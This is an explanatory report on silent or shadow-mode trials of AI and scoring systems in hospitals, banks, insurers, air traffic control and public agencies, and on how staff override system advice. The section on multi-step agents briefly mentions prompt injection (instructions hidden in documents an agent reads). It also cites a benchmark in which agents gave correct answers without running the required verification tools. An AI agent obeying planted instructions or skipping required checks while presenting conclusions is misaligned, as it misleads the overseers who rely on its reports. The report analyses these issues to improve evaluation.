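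The vast majority of the trials reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and sensitivity. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the hospital had established about the patient, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. A technical score is reliable only if the records used to calculate it are accurate. For example, a pneumonia model can score well against incorrect billing codes, and a doctor would discover the errors by reading the notes and looking at the X-ray.

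The reviewers also found relatively little about the people who would use these systems. A silent trial can show whether staff would have time to use the system and whether they understand its screens, though not how they respond to its advice. In Toronto, people without training could get a prediction in under a minute, and clinicians, trainees and patient representatives helped design the interface.

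Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials concentrated on measures with no clinical use, while others did the bare minimum and gave no details of performance in the clinic. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in a second review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, describing the evidence from silent trials as "conceptually unsettled". They searched for studies of medical AI after the development stage and included only 18. The direct evidence from live use came mainly from rich countries and was skewed towards radiology.

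Some of the confusion is over what counts as a silent trial. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, published in 2026, describes itself as a "retrospective shadow-mode" evaluation. It compared a language model's antibiotic choices with those of clinicians for 493 past admissions, rather than running the model during live care. The model followed a set of prescribing rules more closely than the clinicians did. The paper notes that this doesn't show that patients would have done better, and it recommends a live shadow trial as the next step.

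### CANAIRI and the missing guidance

Melissa McCradden leads the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, or CANAIRI, which she and colleagues launched to write guidance for silent trials. In the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), she traced the project to work at SickKids in 2019 and recalled her surprise that silent trials were not common practice elsewhere. The team planned to review the literature and interview practitioners, then survey experts to agree on practical guidance, and finally produce materials for patients, clinicians, developers and decision-makers. By early 2025 the project had a steering group of 30 people.

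CANAIRI prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants hospitals to test more than accuracy. Its list includes how people work with the tool, how the tool fits with other systems, its cost, its environmental effects, and whether the public accepts it. A small hospital may struggle to cover all of that for every product it buys, so the guidance will be more useful if it ranks the checks by priority.

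As of February 2026 the guidance was still in development, and McCradden was calling for silent trials to become mandatory when adopting AI in medicine. If regulators required silent trials before anyone had agreed on what they should include, a hospital could comply by reporting little more than an AUROC.

In the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial at SickKids the "algorithm graveyard", but doesn't name any of the systems that ended there. The Toronto kidney model could easily have been abandoned too if nobody had checked the file format. Hospitals have little reason to write up models they abandon, so the 75 published trials probably overrepresent successes. Knowing why a model failed would help other hospitals that are considering a similar one.

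### Two recent trials

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay longer than three days, which would help the hospital plan its beds. It was right in 88% of cases in the test set and 77.6% of the 1,052 admissions in the silent trial, which ran from January to June 2024.

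The paper calls the live results consistent with the earlier ones, which seems generous because the error rate rose from 12% to 22%. That is about 110 more wrong predictions than the hospital would have expected from the test set. The paper also reports that its models outperformed clinicians, but that comparison involved six clinicians, 50 past cases and a different model, so it doesn't show how clinicians would have done on the live admissions.

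The other trial tested a language model for detecting sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at UC San Diego Health added the language model to COMPOSER, an existing model that calculates a risk score every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. Many of COMPOSER's alarms were false because other conditions can produce similar data, so the language model reads the doctors' notes when the score is in an uncertain middle range.

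The combined system works as follows:

- If the risk score is above 0.75, it raises an alarm without consulting the language model.
- If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or suspected bacterial infection. It goes through the notes three times for each sign, and the majority answer counts.
- A separate calculation uses those signs to rank 19 possible conditions, including severe sepsis, heart failure and pancreatitis.
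- The system raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The researchers ran this silently in two emergency departments from May 2024 and analysed 754 visits over six weeks. Of the combined system's alarms, 58.2% were for patients with sepsis, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both versions caught 70.8% of septic patients. Precision on past cases had been 52.9%, so it did not drop on live data, even though some notes were unfinished when the language model read them. That model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is now several generations old. The comparison includes only patients whose risk score exceeded 0.5 at some point, so the 70.8% figure leaves out septic patients whose score never did.

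### The failures that silent trials find

The problems in these trials involve the data feed, the population, the timing, the labels and the number of alerts. One system can have several at once.

Data feed failures are often hard to see because nothing crashes. The Toronto model accepted PNG files without an error and produced a confident prediction for each. In a less dramatic case at Stanford, Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models silently for five weeks in early 2023. Each predicted, when a doctor ordered a laboratory test, whether the result would be abnormal. AUROC was lower on live data for all 12, falling from 0.80 to 0.79 for calcium and from 0.79 to 0.71 for sodium, the largest drop. The researchers suggested several possible causes, including imperfect matching between the research database and the live record, but didn't work out how much each contributed. A drop of five points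 is harder to notice than a model that flags every patient, because it is visible only if somebody compares the live score with the old one. The comparison cost under $300 in computing, although the staff who set it up cost far more.

The patient population can also change. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, published in 2021, describes a model that used chest X-rays to predict whether a patient would get worse within 96 hours. In the test set, 20.3% of X-rays preceded a deterioration. When the hospital ran the model silently in May and June 2020, only 38 of 375 (10.1%) did. A drop like this makes a larger share of alarms false, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If both were 80%, precision would be about 50% in the first group and 31% in the second. The mix can also change within one hospital. In the Toronto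 trials, the share of scans showing obstructed kidneys fell from 26% in the first trial to 11% in the second.

Timing failures occur when information arrives too late for the model, or the model's output arrives too late for staff. Corbin and colleagues suspect that some data that seemed to be available at prediction time in the research database were not yet available in live use. For example, a diagnosis dated Monday might not have been entered until Thursday. In San Diego, the system has little time to give a warning. It starts making predictions two hours after a nurse first assesses the patient, and half of the septic patients met the definition of sepsis within 2.3 hours of that assessment, so for many of them it could have given little or no advance notice. It also can't use the language model until a doctor has started writing a note.

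Labels, the recorded outcomes that evaluators treat as the right answers, can be wrong or measure something else, even when every patient has one. In Toronto, "obstructed" meant that the child had surgery, which depends on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes as well as on the kidney. If a surgeon operated unnecessarily, a model that correctly predicted no obstruction would be marked wrong.

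In the San Diego study, two physicians reviewed 50 alarms that counted as false because the patient did not have sepsis, and agreed that bacterial infection had been suspected at the time in 31 of them. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that most of these patients would have benefited from the alarm. That's plausible, but the reviewers co-wrote the study, and the alarm would have added little if the treating doctors already suspected an infection. The abstract states that these patients "had bacterial infections", which the review didn't establish.

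Even an accurate system can produce more alerts than staff can handle. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used. *From Algorithm to Bedside* summarises an outside evaluation at a large academic hospital, in which the model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues give its precision as 12%. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, then, the model flagged about 180 patients, of whom about 22 had sepsis, and missed about 44 others who had it. A silent trial could have produced the same count before any nurse had to answer the alerts, though this evaluation wasn't one.

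In San Diego, adding the language model cut false alarms in a 20-bed unit from about 16 a day to about four. The second figure might be too low because of how the researchers counted. For patients with sepsis, an alarm counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but for patients without sepsis, it counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. The live system is designed to alert nurses whenever severe sepsis is in the top five and an infection is suspected. If the researchers applied the rule as written, the total leaves out some false alarms that would have gone to nurses. A hospital planning to turn on such a system should count every alert that staff would have received.

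### Consent and hidden warnings

Hospitals often run silent trials without asking each patient for consent. The San Diego ethics board waived the consent requirement. Stanford treated its models' access to live records as part of the hospital's own quality improvement work. The argument is that the output can't affect anyone's care and the data are already in the record. In an emergency department, requiring consent would also exclude many of the sickest patients, on whom a sepsis model most needs to be tested.

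Even so, patients may have views about their records being used to develop a product. In Toronto, 68% of 44 people who answered a questionnaire after a clinic visit supported using AI in their care. Those who didn't worried that it would replace their relationship with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The questions were about AI as part of care, so the answers don't show what families think of hidden testing. A reasonable compromise is for hospitals to announce their silent trials publicly and let patients opt out where practical.

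Silent trials also raise the harder question of what to do when a hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger. The San Diego figures imply that about 98 patients with sepsis triggered an alarm that no nurse saw. Staff may already have been treating many of them, and the paper doesn't report how many would have been treated sooner if nurses had seen the alarm.

The main argument for withholding a model's warnings during a silent trial is that nobody yet knows whether they are worth acting on. If the Toronto researchers had called the clinic about every child the model flagged, they would have called about all 150. Some of those children might have had a catheter and a radioactive tracer unnecessarily. Acting on the warnings would also have spoiled the trial by changing the outcomes.

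This defence is weaker when a person can confirm the danger without relying on the model. Suppose an evaluator opens the log to investigate an alarm and sees a dangerously high potassium result that nobody has acted on. The evaluator should call the ward, because the result itself is reason to act, however it was found. Medical researchers already face this situation when a study scan reveals an unexpected tumour.

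A hospital can avoid the dilemma by leaving the log unread until the trial ends, but then it is choosing not to know which patients the system flagged. A better plan for high-risk conditions is to have a clinician outside the treating team review the most extreme outputs each day and contact the ward only if the patient's record independently supports the warning. Researchers would have to log each of these calls and analyse those patients separately. The results would still be useful if calls were rare, and frequent calls would be a strong sign that the hospital was missing patients in danger.

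Another option is to hide the output only until the clinician has decided. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes such a trial at Singapore General Hospital, where five nurses and five junior doctors tested a chatbot that answers questions about preparing patients for surgery. They finalised each decision before asking the chatbot, then recorded whether its answer matched. The hospital's research office classed the trial as quality assessment and judged that it didn't need ethics approval. With this design, a clinician who sees a worrying answer can still reconsider, but doing so means the system has affected care, which weakens the case for skipping ethics review. The clinicians also judged for themselves whether the chatbot agreed with them, which is less reliable than blind adjudication.

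The justification for hiding warnings also weakens as evidence grows. Nobody can say in the first week whether a model helps, but after six months of accurate warnings the hospital has good reason to think that showing them to staff would help some patients. It should therefore decide before the trial starts how long the silent period will last and what results would end it early. If the results are promising but it's still unclear whether patients would benefit, Corbin and colleagues suggest that a randomised trial may be appropriate. Some clinicians would see the output and a control group would not, as in a later trial in Kenya.

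## Shadow runs in banking, insurance and air traffic control

Hospitals usually compare a silent model with their clinicians, while banks more often compare a new model (the challenger) with the one it would replace (the champion). Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) write in *Model Validation Practice in Banking* that validation should ensure that a model is conceptually sound, produces valid outcomes and is consistently monitored. A shadow run checks the challenger's outcomes on live cases.

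### Challenger models

A bank might, for example, screen card payments for fraud with a live model, the champion, which scores each payment in a fraction of a second and declines the riskiest. During the shadow run, the bank sends the same data to a new model, the challenger, which writes its scores to a separate log and can't decline anything. The challenger has to score each payment at the same moment as the champion, because by overnight the data could also include where the card was used next.

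The bank can check most of the results because cardholders dispute payments they didn't make, and when the champion blocks a payment, the bank can ask the cardholder whether it was genuine. A lender testing a credit model can't check the results this way for applicants it refused.

Suppose the bank processes a million payments in a month, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and sets each model's cut-off so that the model flags 5,000 payments.

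| Type of payment | Payments | Frauds | Champion flags | Frauds it catches | Challenger flags | Frauds it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In shops | 700,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 220 |
| Online, domestic | 250,000 | 900 | 2,500 | 500 | 2,200 | 640 |
| Online, foreign | 50,000 | 700 | 1,500 | 400 | 2,000 | 340 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 5,000 | 1,200 |

Overall, the challenger catches 100 more frauds for the same number of flags. On foreign online payments, though, it catches 60 fewer frauds and flags 560 more genuine payments. A bank that looked only at the totals would switch to the challenger and then get complaints from customers whose genuine payments, such as hotel bookings abroad, had been flagged.

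The bank next reviews the foreign payments that only one model flagged. Investigators might find that the merchant's country code often arrives a few seconds late, so the challenger scores many of these payments without it. The bank could then fix the feed and repeat the run. If the feed is fine, the bank might keep the champion for foreign payments and use the challenger for the rest.

Even a careful run can't show everything the challenger would have caught, because the champion's decisions change what happens next. Thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase before making a large one. If the champion blocks the card after a $2 test, the thief never attempts the $900 purchase. The log then shows only a miss for a challenger that would have missed the first payment but caught the second.

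Lenders also use "champion/challenger" to mean a live split, in which the challenger decides a small share of applications. This shows what happens to people the champion would have refused, but it isn't shadow mode, because the challenger determines whether real applicants get loans.

### Money-laundering alerts

Money laundering is harder to check than card fraud because no cardholder calls to complain, so the bank can usually compare a system's output only with its investigators' decisions.

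Banks' public claims about these systems are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, a customer story published by the vendor, Google Cloud, HSBC reports that its AI system identifies two to four times as much suspicious activity as the previous system, with 60% fewer alerts. If "suspicious activity" means alerts that investigators judged suspicious, the share of alerts worth raising rose five- to tenfold (2 ÷ 0.4 and 4 ÷ 0.4). That would be a large improvement for investigators, who spend much of their time closing false alarms.

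But a new system could match the lower end of these figures and still miss much of what the old one found. Suppose a bank (not HSBC) runs two monitoring systems on the same customers for the same months and investigates every alert from both.

| Which system raised the alert | Alerts | Suspicious on investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 35 |
| Old system only | 850 | 15 |
| New system only | 250 | 65 |

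The new system raises 400 alerts instead of 1,000 and finds 100 suspicious cases instead of 50, but it misses 15 of the 50 cases that the old system found. Whether the bank can accept those misses depends on what the 15 cases are. If they are mostly small cash deposits near the reporting threshold, the bank could keep one old rule to catch them and drop the other old rules.

Banks commonly combine older rules with newer models. Drew Galow, who manages money-laundering models at the Canadian bank BMO, said in CPA Canada's *Anti-money laundering can benefit from AI* that BMO had moved about 50 to 60% of its rule-based transaction monitoring to machine learning or advanced analytics. A bank that replaces its rules gradually can compare each group of rules with its replacement, which makes losses like those 15 cases easier to trace.

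The table can also be used to estimate roughly how many suspicious cases both systems missed. The new system found 35 of the old system's 50 suspicious cases, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all suspicious cases, the 100 it found came from a total of about 143. The two systems together found 115, so both missed about 28. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that the cases the old system caught were no easier than average for the new one to catch. But both systems are likely to catch the most blatant cases, so the true number missed is probably higher.

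Checking the 250 alerts that only the new system raised is extra work, because no analyst would otherwise have opened them. They can also create a legal duty to report. Flagright's *Designing a real world transaction monitoring pilot in 30 days*, a sales guide from a vendor of such software, recommends feeding the new system a copy of the bank's transactions and using its alerts only for evaluation, not for blocking payments or regulatory reporting. This protects customers from a faulty system. But once an investigator finds good reason for suspicion in one of these alerts, the bank has to treat the case like any other, and the reporting deadline applies. The bank should have compliance staff ready to take over such cases before the run starts.

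A bank testing a system that investigates alerts, like the one in the caterer's case, can more simply compare the system's decisions with its analysts' decisions, because an analyst decides every alert anyway. The bank still needs blind adjudication of a sample, because analysts make mistakes too.

### Insurance, and why so few results are public

No insurer appears to have published detailed shadow-run results for claims or underwriting that include the number of cases and an independent check of the disagreements. The method would work much as it does in banking, but insurers would have trouble deciding what counts as the right answer.

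If an adjuster settles a water damage claim for £8,000 and the hidden model suggested £5,000, the insurer can't use the payment to show that the model was too low, because the adjuster chose the payment. The insurer would need an independent surveyor to estimate the repair cost for a sample of claims. For serious injury claims, the full cost may not be clear for years, long after the insurer has replaced the model.

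Underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and at what price, has a version of the selective labels problem. Suppose the insurer quotes a driver £500 and the shadow model would have quoted £400. If the driver buys a cheaper policy elsewhere, the insurer never sees that driver's claims. The new model is also likely to win many drivers from competitors whose risk it has underestimated, because it would offer them unusually low prices. A shadow run covers only customers who accepted the old price, so it could make the new model look more profitable than it would be.

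Banks and insurers have several reasons to keep their results private. A detailed report on a system for detecting fraud or money laundering would help criminals avoid it, and would also help competitors. US banks can't reveal that they filed a suspicious activity report on someone, which limits what they can say about individual cases. Reporting that a new system caught 65 cases the old one missed would also show that the bank had been missing them, which might draw the attention of a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer. University hospitals, by contrast, employ researchers whose careers depend on publishing.

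Most of the written record is therefore meant for supervisors. *What is parallel testing*, by Abrigo, a company that sells software to banks, recommends comparing models partly because doing so shows examiners that management "took reasonable steps" to prevent gaps. The page relies on the supervisory guidance SR 11-7. US agencies replaced most of that guidance in April 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether a test that a bank designs to reassure examiners is also rigorous.

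### Air traffic control

In an air traffic shadow trial, controllers direct live traffic as usual while a new tool runs on the same radar and flight-plan data, and none of its output reaches pilots. In an article from CANSO, the industry body for air traffic services, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, human performance lead at Austria's Austro Control, calls for testing planning tools on large historical datasets and then in live parallel runs with operators before activating them. The tool also has to respond quickly, because a suggested turn is useless once the aircraft has passed the point where it would have turned.

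Aviation researchers used shadow trials well before the current generation of AI. In 2012 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a remote tower, where controllers watch the airfield through cameras, at Erfurt airport. Controllers at the video screens and controllers in the normal tower watched the same test aircraft at the same time and reported on its manoeuvres. Those using the screens were significantly worse at telling certain manoeuvres apart. The tool was a display rather than an AI system, but the design was strong because the researchers knew what the aircraft had done, so they didn't have to assume that the controllers in the tower were always right.

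The most ambitious AI trial is Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. According to Aerospace America, the plan for 2026 is to give an AI agent real-time information about aircraft over England and have it send instructions to digital copies of them in a simulated airspace, known as a digital twin. The researchers will then compare the agent's performance with that of the human controllers at NATS's centre in Swanwick.

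Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, call this the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace. In January 2026 the team was still building the one-way live data feed, and no results from the trial appear to be public yet. The digital twin covers the high-altitude airspace run from Swanwick, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and simplifies the busier airspace around London's airports. It includes military and police aircraft only where they affect civil traffic. Success in the trial would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent would handle arrivals at Heathrow.

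Scoring the agent will be difficult even with perfect data. It is easy to count how often aircraft come too close, but a controller can keep every aircraft safely apart and still pass badly organized traffic to the next sector. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) argues that automated tests alone are not enough because good controlling is so hard to quantify. The Bluebird team adapted the basic course for trainee controllers into a "Machine Basic Training" framework, so that people can assess an agent on the skills they teach trainees. These assessors will have to accept that two good controllers may solve the same conflict differently. In experiments, controllers have rejected their own earlier solutions when they thought a machine had produced them.

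The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been much less open about Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), a tool that already helps manage air traffic. SMART comes from a 12-year, $875 million contract. In October 2026, when the FAA was introducing it above Washington's three main airports, a group of lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. Their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) also cites several sources who claimed that frontline safety workers had learned of the rollout only days in advance or not at all. By late November the rollout was nationwide and House Democrats were still asking for details of the testing (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The FAA may have tested SMART thoroughly, in shadow mode or otherwise, but without published results neither Congress nor the controllers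 can judge how well it performed.

### When the system takes several steps

A fraud model gives one score per payment, whereas an agent takes a series of actions, choosing each new one after seeing the result of the last. To investigate the caterer's alert, an agent might read the account history, search a company register, ask the branch for invoices, look into the foreign company that received the $55,000, and then write its recommendation.

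In shadow mode, the bank has to block or simulate any action that would affect the outside world. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that handle faults in computer systems, recommends letting the agent investigate live alerts with read-only access while only people can make changes. The surrounding software enforces this limit by keeping passwords out of the text that the model processes, so the bank doesn't have to trust the model to obey an instruction. These limits also make it safer to test the agent for vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. *The Integrator Advantage* lists such attacks among the problems that shadow mode can expose.

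Some read-only actions have effects too. A lender's formal credit search can leave a mark on the applicant's file, and asking another bank about a customer may reveal that the customer is under investigation. Blocking an action can change how the agent behaves. If the agent tries to email the branch and gets an error message, it may give up on the invoices or try something it would never do in normal use. If the software pretends to have sent the email, the agent may wait for a reply that can't come.

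The bigger difficulty is that the agent soon takes different steps from the analyst. Suppose the analyst's third step is to ask for invoices, while the agent's is to ask who owns the foreign company. The analyst didn't ask about the owner, so the record can't show what the agent would have learned or done next. If the agent has a 90% chance of matching the analyst at each step, independent of the other steps, it has a 59% chance of matching all of the first five steps and a 35% chance of matching all of the first ten.

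In air traffic control, the simulated traffic diverges from the real traffic within minutes. An airliner at 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute, and controllers typically keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart. If the agent turns an aircraft a minute earlier than the controller did, the simulation may contain a conflict that didn't occur in the real traffic, or lack one that did.

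### Comparing an agent with the human record

One response is to compare the agent with the analyst step by step. The evaluator gives the agent everything the analyst had seen up to that step, records what it would do next, then returns it to the analyst's path and repeats this at the next step. The bank gets a usable comparison for every step of every case and can see at which step the agent goes wrong.

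This method counts harmless differences as errors, such as checking the register before reading the account history. It also doesn't test how the agent handles its own mistakes, because the evaluator keeps correcting them. The computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that when a system imitates an expert, the harm from its errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, because one early error can lead to errors in every later step. With an error rate of 2% per step, a ten-step case contains 0.2 errors on average if someone corrects the agent each time. Without corrections, the average could be as high as 2 bad steps (0.02 × 10 × 10), and for a 20-step case as high as 8.

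The bank could instead let the agent follow its own path and compare only its final recommendation with the analyst's. This takes few resources and ignores harmless differences in method, but the agent may reach the right answer without doing the work. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on a benchmark modelled on "know your customer" checks, in which a firm verifies who its customers are. Agents reached between 31% and 49% of their correct answers without running any of the required verification tools. For a frontier model, the figure was 48%.

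When most alerts flag innocent activity, an agent that closes them all without opening a file will usually be right, so the bank can't judge it by its decisions alone. The bank also needs to check which tools the agent ran and whether its reasons rest on what those tools returned. It should check its analysts' files in the same way, since people skip steps too.

*One Step at a Time* proposes dividing the procedure into fixed steps before the run, each with a structured record of its inputs and outputs. An evaluator can then trace a disagreement to a single step. But an agent on a fixed path can't follow an unexpected lead, and following leads is much of what a good investigator does.

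Replaying cases in a simulator lets the agent act and see the consequences. Bluebird's digital twin is designed for this, and its simulated aircraft follow the agent's instructions. Simulation works fairly well for aircraft because their movements follow physics, though small errors add up. An aircraft at 450 knots travels about 112 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so a 2% error in its predicted speed puts it more than 2 nautical miles out of place, nearly half the usual minimum separation. Keane and colleagues don't yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use.

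A simulator can also hide mistakes that it shares with the agent. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an agent that incorporates Bluebird's twin. Before acting, Mallard simulates the next 15 minutes under each alternative instruction. It assumes that it will give no further instructions, in case communications fail. If the twin makes aircraft climb too quickly and the researchers also use it to score Mallard, the agent's plans will look safer than they are. Live data can reveal some of these errors, because the researchers can compare the twin's predictions with the real paths of aircraft that received the same instructions.

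People are much harder to simulate than aircraft. In a replay of the caterer's case, the software can provide the invoices if the agent asks for them, because the analyst collected them. If the agent asks who owns the foreign company, the software has to return nothing or invent an answer. A language model playing the branch manager could invent a plausible answer, but if it has read the closed file, its answer may hint at the analyst's conclusion.

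A bank could reasonably combine these methods. It could run the agent live until it first takes a different step, have experts judge whether that step was sensible, and use replay to explore what might have followed. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* suggests comparing evidence quality, cost, time taken and how often the agent declined to answer in a replay, as well as the answers themselves. It also recommends extending an agent's authority based on the authority it has already exercised, rather than on the model's capability. By that standard, a read-only run can support letting an agent investigate alerts, but the bank would need a small live release before letting it freeze an account. If the agent then starts taking more actions that the evidence doesn't support, or its data sources change, the bank would return it to shadow mode under the survey's approach.

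## Records of advice accepted and overridden

In advisory mode, staff leave a record each time they accept or override the system's advice. Hospitals have some of the longest-running records, because prescribing software has warned doctors about drug interactions and allergies for decades. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than AI, but the doctor still has to choose whether to follow or override them.

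### Medication alerts

A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. People still quote this range, but *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, credits it to a different group.

Later records are mostly near the top of the range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. It compares this with rates of 58%, 88% and 95% in early studies and 91%, 94% and 96% in recent ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where staff overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. The software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient.

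Such figures usually prompt worries about alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to important ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss an alert that could have prevented harm.

But overriding most alerts can also be correct. The 2025 review describes a hospital whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% proved clinically insignificant. A doctor with perfect judgment would have overridden those 92% and acted on the other four or so. A doctor who dismissed 92% of alerts at random would have the same override rate but would miss nearly all the important ones. The override rate alone can't distinguish these two doctors, which is the same ambiguity found in the acceptance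 formula.

The hospital withdrew the alerts and redesigned them, cutting their number by 75%. If it removed only insignificant alerts, about 12 per admission remained, including the four important ones. The perfect doctor's override rate would then fall from 92% to 68% with no change in judgment. So a hospital whose override rate falls after a redesign can't assume that its doctors have become more attentive.

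Judging whether an override was right requires reading the patient's record. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, published in 2013, did this for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already removed many unimportant interaction alerts, and doctors accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts that remained. The researchers randomly picked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

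Even the clinicians who overrode alerts most often were right about two-thirds of the time, but nearly a third of their overrides were wrong, which is a lot for alerts that are supposed to be important. The result may not apply to clinicians who override less. The review also left out accepted alerts, and some doctors may have replaced a suitable drug because of a warning.

Mistakes may also be concentrated in one type of alert. The researchers in the Saudi study assessed 307 alerts and found that drug allergy warnings were the type staff most often overrode wrongly. Those mistakes can cause anaphylactic shock. Warnings about duplicate drugs were very common at the same hospitals, so the overall rate of 95% gives little idea of how staff responded to allergy warnings.

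### Overrides in lending

Lenders need to track overrides in both directions. In a low-side override, an officer approves an applicant whose credit score is below the cut-off. In a high-side override, the officer refuses an applicant whose score is above it. Lenders rarely publish these figures, so the example below uses invented ones.

| Credit score | Applicants | Officers approve | Officers refuse | Override rate |
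|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 650 | 598 | 52 | 8% (high-side) |
| Below the cut-off | 350 | 21 | 329 | 6% (low-side) |

The lender could also divide the 21 low-side overrides by all 619 approvals, which gives 3.4% instead of 6%. As with acceptance rates, two lenders' override rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

Low-side overrides are unusual because the lender eventually learns whether they were good decisions. Suppose the lender has made 200 loans to applicants who scored below the cut-off, and the model predicted that 15% would default. If only 16 (8%) do, the officers probably chose people safer than their scores suggested, perhaps because they had seen a signed job contract that the model hadn't. If 30 default, the officers did no better than the model predicted. Even if only 16 default, the loans may be unprofitable, so the lender should also compare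 them with loans to people who scored just above the cut-off.

High-side overrides are subject to the selective labels problem, because the lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can ask a second officer to review a sample of the refusals, or check credit records to see whether the applicants repaid loans from other lenders. The credit records are also biased, since other lenders will have lent mainly to the safer applicants.

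A rising override rate could have several causes. If low-side overrides double, the cut-off may have become too strict for current conditions, or the lender may have started paying officers a bonus for each loan. If high-side overrides rise, officers may know that a large local employer is about to close, or they may have become nervous after a few bad loans.

The lender can narrow down the cause by splitting the rate by branch, officer, date and recorded reason. A rise at every branch in the same month suggests a change in the model, the data or the economy, while a rise at one branch suggests a local cause. The lender should also check whether officers make more exceptions for some groups of applicants than for others with similar finances, because this discretion can conceal unlawful discrimination.

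### Officials who rarely disagree

In some public agencies, by contrast, officials override the system in only a few percent of cases. The best-known examples predate the current generation of AI and use fairly simple scoring formulas.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that they did so in just under 1% of cases in early statistics, and that the rate remained below 4%.

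Despite the clerks' agreement with the system, 44% of local job centres said in an official evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should change. The labour ministry also hadn't designed the profiles to predict who would find a job. It had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the split to 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people.

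This change gives a rough test of the clerks' corrections. Suppose each person has one right profile, and the new formula moved 10% of people to a different one. For each person moved, at least one of the two profiles was wrong, so the error rates of the two versions must add up to at least 10%. If clerks had openly corrected every error, their override rates would also have added up to at least 10%. But both rates were below 4%, so they added up to less than 8%. Clerks therefore either accepted some wrong profiles or corrected them in ways that didn't count as overrides.

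*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes how some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. A clerk who wanted a different profile could choose different answers in the questionnaire. The system then produced that profile, and the log recorded an acceptance.

Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, break the terms of temporary leave, or harm themselves or others. About 100 staff known as validators check its ratings. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, estimated in an interview that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

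According to an official 2014 report cited in the same article, RisCanvi had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. More than four in five of the people it rated likely to reoffend did not. The validators' agreement doesn't make these ratings more accurate, but they weren't necessarily wrong to accept them, because a medium risk of reoffending is still a risk and they may have had no better way to tell who would reoffend.

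Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, considers it about as accurate as human experts but more lenient. If the validators would also have been stricter than RisCanvi on their own, their 95% agreement with it suggests that seeing its rating influenced them. The prisons could test this by asking validators to rate some prisoners before seeing the algorithm's rating.

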